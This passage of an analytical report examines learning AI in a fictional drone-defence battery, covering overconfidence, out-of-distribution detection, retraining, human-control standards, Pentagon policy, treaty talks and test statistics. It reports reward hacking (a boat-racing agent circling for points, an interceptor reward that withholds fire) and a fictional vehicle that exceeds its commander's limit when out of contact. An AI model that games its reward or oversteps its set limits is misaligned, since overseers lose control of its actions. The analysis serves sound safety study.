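Newer models can also report high confidence when their answers become unreliable. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two small models to identify the food in a photograph from four possible answers. Under severe simulated darkness, one model's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words distinguished right answers from wrong ones very well when the picture was mildly damaged, but they also hardly changed in severe darkness. The study used only about 100 pictures for each condition,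 but it is relevant to military use because models of this size might fit on a drone.

Large models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them questions about invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated a confidence of about 98 per cent and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and a few percentage points overconfident when it had to find them among others. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Sánchez works for a company, the test had 41 questions, and several results depended on how the grading software treated differently worded answers.

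In a harder test, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems that survived checking was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, because it solved 23.5 per cent of those it rated at 75 per cent or more and 7.1 per cent of the rest. A staff officer with such a model could reasonably use its confidence to decide which of its proposals to look at first, but should not put the confidence figure in a briefing.

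Overconfidence may come partly from how a model is trained. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work which found that models trained to reproduce examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while training on rewards pushes them towards overconfidence. But in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, two models judged their own accuracy better than the human tester did, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. These results may not carry over to pictures of missiles.

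### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Engineers often add a second calculation to flag inputs unlike the training data. The simplest method flags any input for which the model's highest score is low. Another measures how far the model's internal numbers for an input are from those for the training examples. A third compresses the input, tries to rebuild it, and flags it if the copy is poor, on the theory that software trained on familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it is part of the model and a wrapper if it is a separate program around it. Filters need less computing power, but their performance depends heavily on the model they check.

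Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors of the first two types measure the wrong thing, and that bigger models and more data don't fix this. A model can be uncertain about something familiar, such as a drone at the edge of camera range, which may score 0.5 however many distant drones were in the training data. It can also be certain about something new, such as the light aircraft that scored 0.9997, so a detector that flags low scores would miss it. Distance is also unreliable. If training kept only the features that separate metal drones from birds, the model's internal numbers for a plywood drone may be close to those for birds, and the detector will treat it as an ordinary bird.

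The quadcopter that changes sides is worse still, because it looks familiar and no detector that checks only the input can flag it. Familiar objects can also cause dangerous errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that recent work on object detectors focuses on flagging new things in a scene rather than predicting safety-critical failures, such as a missed pedestrian. Even when the crew gets a warning, they may not learn much from it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily, so a new type of drone and a dirty lens might produce the same warning.

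In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) used aerial photographs to test tools that detect unfamiliar images. Their smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on familiar photographs to 84.4 per cent on photographs from another collection. Detectors that judged one image at a time took a few thousandths of a second or less. But given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, they identified the unfamiliar one only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the threshold was set to classify 95 per cent of one group correctly, they misclassified 83 to 88 per cent of the other group.

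Detectors that compared whole batches of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set generally did better, and tended to improve as the batches grew. But the invented battery follows 10,000 tracks a month, or about 14 an hour, so a batch of 64 would take more than four and a half hours to collect. An alarm would then show that something about the tracks had changed, which would help the corps monitor drift, but a crew still wouldn't know which track to distrust.

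### Rewards that leave a loophole

Software trained by reinforcement learning can also do exactly what its reward encourages and still produce the wrong result. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and drove the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

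A military version could look much more sensible than a burning boat. Suppose engineers train the battery's interceptor to gain one point for each drone it destroys and lose one for each missile it wastes. If the chance of a hit is p, the expected reward for firing is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above one half. The trained software will therefore hold fire against any drone it is more likely to miss than hit, including one heading for the ammunition. The engineers wanted to save missiles and forgot to give the depot a value. If the simulator contained few drones that were hard to hit, the software would have earned excellent scores and nobody would have noticed the omission.

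Language models can also follow the wording of a request but miss its intention. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the model's answers were correct for the problems as written, but only because the researchers had left out some conditions. In one, the wording allowed a certain number to be zero, which made the equation trivial. Khaitan and colleagues don't attribute this to training on rewards, but a headquarters that types orders into a planning system should still expect such answers.

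Distribution shift also works differently for an agent that acts. Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in what the agent senses, such as nightfall, from changes in how the world responds to its actions, such as less grip on the tyres. For an interceptor, the second kind of change might come from a strong wind or a heavier battery. Because the agent's own moves determine what it meets next, a small mistake early in a chase can carry it into positions that never came up in the simulator.

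The York review notes that full assurance would require exploring every combination of situation and action. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of quantities needed to describe a situation grows. With ten quantities, each with ten possible values, there are 10¹⁰ situations, and a simulator that tries a million a second would cover them all in less than three hours. With twenty quantities, it would need about three million years.

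### What learning in the field adds

A model can also lose skills it had on delivery if the battery retrains it every night on its own recordings. Suppose the model adds w × echo to a track's score, where echo is the strength of the radar return. At first w is +1, because most drones in the original data were metal and most of the other tracks were birds. Then for a month the enemy flies only plywood drones, while friendly helicopters come and go. In the new recordings a strong echo nearly always belongs to a friendly aircraft, so training pushes w down to 0.5, then 0, then −0.5. The model gets better at each night's examples, but when metal drones return, their strong echoes lower their scores instead of raising them.

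Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training reduces error only on the new examples, but changes parameters that the old tasks also use. Mixing old recordings into every round of training helps, but it takes storage and computing time and can slow down learning the new pattern. Forgetting is also hard to notice, because the crew has no failures to report as long as no metal drones are flying.

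Feedback loops are a separate problem. In the earlier example, crews fired at storks because the console marked them, and the next model learned from the recordings to mark more storks. A feedback loop can also make a model miss real threats. For example, a plywood reconnaissance drone might score 0.55, which is too low to trigger an alert on the console, so nobody looks at it. Overnight, the software labels as harmless every track that the crew ignored. The next version scores the same drone at 0.4, and the one after that at 0.3. By then the drone has photographed the depot three times, and all three flights are labelled harmless in the training data.

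Records of success can also be wrong. The INSS essay on losing the loop points out that news of an attack's effects may come through the same data systems that informed the decision. If the battery's software counts a drone as destroyed whenever its track disappears, a drone that drops behind a hill is recorded as a hit, and training reinforces whatever led to the shot. The essay offers an argument rather than measurements, but the argument is convincing wherever nobody inspects the wreckage.

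The enemy also has good reason to influence what the system learns. Frozen models can be deceived too. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in the article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. But camouflage against a frozen model works only while it is in place. If the model learns in the field, the enemy's behaviour becomes part of its training data. Camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can then create weaknesses in how the system adapts, according to the opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire. The enemy doesn't have to hack a computer to do this. The effect may outlast the deception, and the enemy can choose when to exploit it. Central retraining also uses field data and so has the same weakness, but people at headquarters have a chance to inspect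 the data first.

### The case for adapting

Freezing a model prevents it from forgetting and stops the enemy from teaching it anything, but the enemy keeps changing. According to IBTimes UK, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said that a newly deployed algorithm still worked but encountered more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that were not in its training videos, so it was very important to refine it in the first five days. Analysts corrected its mistakes and updated it. A week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That figure alone does not show how much the corrections contributed; measuring that would require a comparison with an uncorrected copy.

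In the earlier calculation, suppose retraining raises the battery's accuracy on the unfamiliar tracks from 70 to 90 per cent, but some forgetting lowers its accuracy on the familiar ones from 98 to 96.

| Share of tracks that are unfamiliar | Frozen model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 20% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

The retrained model does better than the frozen one when more than 9.1 per cent of tracks, or one in eleven, are unfamiliar. Below that share, retraining makes the model slightly worse. In a quiet sector the corps would lose little by leaving the model alone, but after a change of enemy tactics a frozen model could make twice as many errors as a retrained one. The averages could still hide a problem like the storks. They also count every error equally, although a crew guarding ammunition would consider some errors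 worse than others.

A trial could settle much of this. Engineers would run a frozen copy and an updated copy of the system on the same new tracks and check both against independent evidence, such as camera footage or wreckage. The trial would have to last through several changes in enemy tactics, including at least one return to an old tactic, to show whether the updated copy had forgotten how to handle it. Engineers would need to report results separately for each type of object and each week, because a six-month average could hide a single night of serious errors.

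Ukraine's combat recordings, if they are dated, might allow a cheap first test of whether regular updates improve a model. Engineers could train a model on everything recorded up to March, freeze one copy, update another every month, and score both on each following month's recordings. Old recordings can't show how an enemy would react to the model or how a crew's decisions would affect the data it learns from. Testing those effects requires live exercises in which the opposing team knows that the system learns and tries to exploit this. If the updated copy scores higher only in the weeks after a change of tactics, the corps has little reason to release a new model every Monday and could retrain only when the enemy does something new.

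## What counts as human control

Retraining only when the enemy changes tactics would give the corps more time to check each release. Whether people would then control the battery depends on what counts as control, which armies, diplomats and philosophers define differently. Most of their standards suit a weapon that engineers finish before a commander receives it, so they are hard to apply to the Monday releases.

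Three situations at the invented battery show how the standards differ. In the first, a crew member has about three seconds to approve or reject each alert. In the second, the battery's commander launches an interceptor drone that chooses its own targets. She limits it to fixed-wing drones, inside a square five kilometres wide, for 30 minutes, but the enemy jams the radio link after ten minutes. In the third, a colonel at the corps studies a model's test results and approves its use, but a month later the batteries are running a retrained version whose results she has never seen.

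### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for human control describe a person's role in the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only after a person approves the target. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with what it calls operator-supervised weapons.

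The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how people use it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack alone, and Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still had to approve each target, so in practice the human was in the loop. Enemy jamming can also change the category. At the invented battery, the interceptor has a human on the loop until the jamming starts and none afterwards. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. A human was therefore in the loop for the choice of target, even if nobody could have called a drone back later.

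These terms also describe little of what the person contributes. In an ordinary month the battery raises 590 alerts, of which 95 are hostile drones and the rest are false alarms. Suppose a crew member has three seconds for each alert and approves 99 per cent of the drones and 90 per cent of the false alarms. Then 17 per cent of the approved targets are drones, compared with 16 per cent of all alerts. If a longer look through the camera let the crew reject 90 per cent of the false alarms, while also rejecting 5 per cent of the drones, 65 per cent of the approved targets would be drones. Both cases count as having a human in the loop. The terms don't cover learning either, since a person can sit at the same console and press the same button while the model behind it changes every Monday.

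### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Since November 2012, when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, US policy has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps the phrase, and neither version defines "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. This is partly reasonable, since a crew defending a ship against twenty missiles can't deliberate over each one, while officers planning a raid on a town may have days. But the vagueness also makes it very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that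 a level of judgment was inappropriate.

The directive defines types of weapon more exactly. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. The interceptor ordered to attack any fixed-wing drone in the square is therefore autonomous, even though its commander chose the type of target, the place and the time.

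It isn't always easy to tell whether a person or a weapon selected the target. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or have begun to select targets themselves.

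The directive would permit the interceptor to continue after it loses the link, but it requires any weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get more input from an operator, and jamming prevents the operator from sending any. So the interceptor may hunt inside the square for the remaining 20 minutes, but it must break off a chase that would take it over the boundary.

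Autonomous weapons normally need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule about learning. It sets no threshold, so officials could easily overlook a change like the one with the storks. Because the directive compares the new version with the approved one, officials should judge ten small weekly changes by their combined effect. Somebody would have to keep the approved version and its results to make that comparison.

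This rule wouldn't apply to the invented battery even if it were American. The battery is semi-autonomous because a crew member approves each target, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend places with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects, not people. So the crew could hand over firing to the software, and the corps could keep retraining the model every week, without senior review. Lower-level officials would still have to test the changes.

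The exemption is understandable, since incoming drones leave little time and have no one aboard. But it assumes that the software can tell a drone from a piloted aircraft, and the battery's early model gave a light aircraft a score of 0.9997. The directive also leaves out unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon, presumably including most of the planning software in headquarters.

### Meaningful human control

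Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, although they don't agree on its definition either. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews to identify four elements that most definitions share. Operators must have enough training and information to make informed decisions. They must also have a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must be reliable, and tests must show that it behaves predictably. Finally, a system of accountability must cover the weapon from its design until it leaves service.

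This is harder to satisfy than the American standard in all three situations at the battery. A person approves every target, but three seconds is probably too little time for an informed decision. After the jamming starts, the commander can't intervene. The colonel's information describes a model that is no longer in use, so her approval isn't informed until someone shows her how the new one behaves. None of the four elements is specifically about learning, but the requirements for informed operators and predictable behaviour are harder to meet when the model changes.

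In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical version of the standard with two conditions, neither of which depends on a person being able to intervene. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

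Suppose a medical helicopter crosses the interceptor's square and the interceptor doesn't fire. If it held back because the aircraft carries a red cross, it tracked a reason its commander would give. If it held back only because helicopters in the training data flew slowly, it might shoot down a faster medical helicopter. Engineers could find out which reason applied by changing one fact at a time in a simulator, as researchers did in the Amidar experiment when they removed enemies from the game.

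An interceptor that has lost its link can still meet both conditions, provided it responds to the right facts and the commander understood its weaknesses when she launched it. Both conditions can go unmet when a crew member rapidly approves each target without knowing what the score means and the model responds to the wrong features.

Learning can improve tracking but make tracing worse. A model retrained to tell storks from drones tracks the crew's reasons better than the old one. But the colonel who understood the old model may not understand its replacement, which would make tracing worse. If each battery's computer retrained its model overnight, there might be nobody who understood the version in use, even if every version were an improvement.

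It is also open to dispute whose reasons the system should track. The corps wants to save missiles, and the crew wants to survive. When a doubtful radar track approaches, a model can't serve both aims, and the two conditions don't determine which should take priority.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and at RAND Australia, consider control the wrong aim for an army. They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They object that such supervision may need a continuous radio link, which the enemy will try to cut, and that it slows down machines whose main advantage is speed. They also find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy so that a person can stay in control.

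They instead propose meaningful human command, which treats the machine as a subordinate under mission command. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested writing down in advance what an autonomous system may do in a range of scenarios. Devitt modelled this on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A soldier is wounded in battle, and air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander tells an unarmed, driverless ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one partly hidden by trees, putting concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust forces it to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the travel time,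 within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message while the vehicle is on the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the field hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working properly. Most people would probably agree, because a human driver who waited by the tree for a signal while the patient bled would be a poor driver. But it is a favourable case because the vehicle has no weapons, everyone agrees on what it should achieve, and exceeding the limit causes a few minutes' delay. An interceptor with the same freedom could infer that its commander wants the depot safe and chase a drone two kilometres past the edge of its square, where there may be a village. Directive 3000.09 would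 require it to break off. A commander who adopts this standard for weapons would need to distinguish the limits the machine may exceed in an emergency from those it may never exceed, which the story doesn't do.

The approach also requires the machine to interpret intent correctly. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a machine, but not the mutual trust that is a principle of mission command. Designers would shape the machine's decisions by building in constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine a commander works under, without aiming to predict everything it will do. One of the paper's examples suggests how the approach could go wrong. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives familiar data too much weight, but the soldiers might conclude that it likes him.

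The vehicle learns only at the end of the story, when it reviews the mission to improve its own systems. It was certified for such missions months earlier, and nobody in the story checks what it learns. The commander approved a detour that the vehicle had already begun, so software that counts approval as success might wrongly learn to treat a limit of 5 per cent as 7 per cent.

The criticism of the older term is strongest against control as direct supervision and weaker against tracking and tracing. Those two conditions allow a machine to act while out of contact with humans, as long as it responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it.

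On a strict reading, the standards would treat the battery's three situations as follows.

| Standard | Approval in three seconds | Link lost after limits are set | Model updated after approval | Does it cover learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Permitted | Only against targets a person has already chosen | Permitted | No |
| Human on the loop | Permitted | Not permitted once nobody can intervene | Permitted | No |
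| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permitted | Permitted within the set time and area | Permitted, sometimes after a new senior review | Only as a change of algorithm |
| Meaningful human control as supervision | Doubtful | Not permitted | Doubtful until users know how the new version behaves | Only through predictability |
| Tracking and tracing | Depends on what the crew and the model respond to | Can be permitted | Only if somebody responsible understands the new version | No, but it affects both conditions |
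| Meaningful human command | Permitted, but more control than necessary | Permitted, perhaps even beyond the limits | Unclear | In passing |

Most of these standards concern human control near the moment of firing. For the updated model, the most important human decision comes earlier, when someone at the corps releases the model.

### The dispute with Anthropic and the pending directive

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to write AI contracts that let the military put a product to "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the disagreement was public by February.

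On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though it did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already limit what it does, and that a private supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

The evidence on overconfident models supports Anthropic's judgment of the technology. The Pentagon has a point about authority, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive and a commander can't stop mid-battle to discuss terms of service. But limiting the military to lawful uses doesn't resolve the worry about reliability, because the law of war sets no maximum error rate for a model.

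The government then cancelled all its contracts with Anthropic and called the company a supply chain risk, according to an unsigned article on Puresource News. The article also reports that Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and that the administration still granted a waiver allowing one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos, to be used at the National Security Agency.

In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It names no company, but parts of it seem to respond to the dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions for up to a year.

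The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition could allow the correction to come after the harm. The invented corps would meet it by noticing the storks on Tuesday and withdrawing the model on Wednesday, regardless of what the crews had fired at in between. The clause on modification would cover a supplier that sent out new parameters overnight without asking. It wouldn't cover the corps's own Monday releases, and it would hardly apply to a model that retrains itself, because no company is modifying it at that moment.

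Continuous monitoring can't be assumed either. According to KJZZ, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but a system that nobody monitors isn't controllable even in the memorandum's sense.

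The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Just Security argued that the directive needed clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. For example, it said the directive should be clearer about how tightly an operator must define a specific target group and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in. The deadline passed in early September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text was still the public standard.

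The Pentagon has been faster with its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Congress may settle part of the question by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the 2027 defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The rules keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its action. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its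 controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

It is unclear from these requirements whether the interceptor could keep hunting under jamming. If operators must be able to intervene throughout an attack, it could not, and the bill would exclude some of the most useful weapons against an enemy with good jammers. If the weapon only has to allow supervision when the link works, the new text adds little in this case. For updated models, much would depend on how officials applied the review process, including its test of whether algorithms "substantially differ".

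The bill had not passed by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. There was no sign of a final version in early December. At that point the Pentagon was still planning to work with Congress on proposals for the new command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The rules could return next year even if this bill fails. They largely follow a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

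### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Their group of experts no longer uses the term "meaningful human control" and now, according to Hepworth and colleagues, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners'. In September 2026 the experts agreed on what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument", which could be the basis for negotiating a treaty.

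States then argued about what to do with these elements. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador drafted a mandate for a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution in favour of negotiations. Support for binding rules at the convention itself was narrower. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts it at 98 states halfway through the review conference in November.

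The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up a large majority. The conference ended with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

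Supporters of a treaty fear unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and a loss of accountability. Human Rights Watch and its allies want new law before autonomous weapons become a normal part of military practice. The Red Cross wants states to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A treaty would also be firmer than national policy. The American directive is an internal rule, and a single memorandum was enough to order changes to it, so other governments can't rely on it to stay the same.

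The American case against a treaty is that the law of war already applies to every weapon, however it works, and that the right amount of human judgment varies with the situation, so a fixed rule would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The White House memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that America's competitors use autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. If it is right about those competitors, a treaty might restrain only the countries that already intended to be careful.

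A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at an Altius whether it waits for approval or whether someone will change that setting in wartime. This weakens the case for a treaty but may not defeat it, because armies that mean to obey the law still need to know what it permits.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would matter most for systems that learn, and it would be the hardest part to write. Since no trained model is fully predictable, negotiators would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow and whether an approved weapon must be tested again after each update. The invented battery attacks drones, so the Red Cross would probably want it restricted rather than banned. If its computer retrained itself each night, the battery might fall under the ban.

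Neither British nor NATO policy guarantees that a person will approve every shot, so governments could drop that requirement without rewriting either policy. Since 2022, British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean either live supervision or limits that a person sets in advance. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call for human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Supporters of relaxing human approval can cite jamming and raids too large for a crew to handle, while opponents can reply that emergency rules tend to become permanent.

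The invented ministry still requires a crew member to approve every engagement. As a compromise, it could let a crew approve all marked tracks in one sector for ten minutes during a raid. The crew would then give up individual approval when alerts are most reliable. But even if a tenth of all tracks were hostile, about one shot in three would be fired at a bird, a friendly aircraft or something else that isn't an enemy drone. The ministry would also have to clear its own aircraft from the sector before the crew gave such an approval.

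## Testing and approving a system that changes

Before the invented ministry could let a crew approve every marked track at once, it would need to know how often the model marks the wrong thing. Testers can measure this, but each result applies only to one version of the model in one set of conditions. The corps replaces its version every Monday, so its testers have a week to learn what might take years of testing for an ordinary missile.

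### What different tests can show

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does the job its users need. Both are fairly straightforward for the battery's conventional software. A tester can confirm from the code that the console marks every track scoring 0.8 or higher and no others. Nobody can write down what makes a track look hostile, so the model has labelled examples in place of such a specification. Testers can verify that it catches 95 per cent of the 1,000 drones in the test set. Validating the model is much harder, because they must also judge whether those drones resemble next month's.

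Testing also comes in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers test the system under controlled conditions in a laboratory or on a range. They might fly the same drone past the radar fifty times, changing only its height, to see when the score drops. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in realistic conditions, ideally against a team that is trying to beat them. This can show what a crew does with a score, for example whether anybody looks through the camera before firing. Some of these findings still hold after a new release, such as that soldiers find the console confusing, but the measured error rates apply only to the old model.

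### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers fly friendly helicopters past the battery and the model never marks one as hostile. If it really fails on a share p of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance of n clean passes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

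p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1 per cent. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers then need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1 per cent.

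The bound holds only for the version and conditions that the testers used. It also requires independent trials, and 3,000 recordings of one helicopter on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The corps's test set had 60 stork tracks. Even if the new model had identified all 60 correctly, the corps could have claimed only that the model misidentifies fewer than 5 per cent of storks.

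Now suppose the invented ministry has a range that can manage 50 live passes a day, or 250 in a working week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean passes needed | Time on the range | Monday releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | just over a day | 0 or 1 |
| 1% | 300 | just over a week | 1 or 2 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12 weeks | 12 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 120 weeks | 120 |

These figures cover one type of object in one set of conditions. Testing separately in day, night, fog and rain would take four times as long. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1 per cent" in each would therefore take 48 weeks, by which time the model under test would be almost a year old.

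If each battery retrained its own model every night, the twenty batteries would produce 140 models a week, and the range could give each fewer than two passes. Even two clean passes would rule out only failure rates above 78 per cent.

Frequent releases also give bad models more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the corps requires 300 trials without a failure, and each of the year's 52 candidates has a true failure rate of 1 per cent. Each would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so two or three would probably pass.

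### Faster tests and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to reuse recordings. In regression testing, engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. The corps did a weak form of this when it compared two averages. A better form counts the tracks that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The new model caught 70 more of the test drones than the old one, but it might have caught 90 that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one caught. The crews would want to know which drones the new model had stopped catching.

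Engineers could also run both models on all of the roughly 46,000 tracks that the twenty batteries record each week, and review only those on which the models disagree. If the models disagreed on 1 per cent of tracks, one person spending a minute on each disagreement would finish in under eight hours. That person would have seen the storks before the crew did. This method can't reveal errors that both models make, and it depends on someone knowing what each object really was. If engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same 11,000 test tracks, its score will reveal little about how well it handles other tracks, so the corps has to keep paying people to collect and label new ones.

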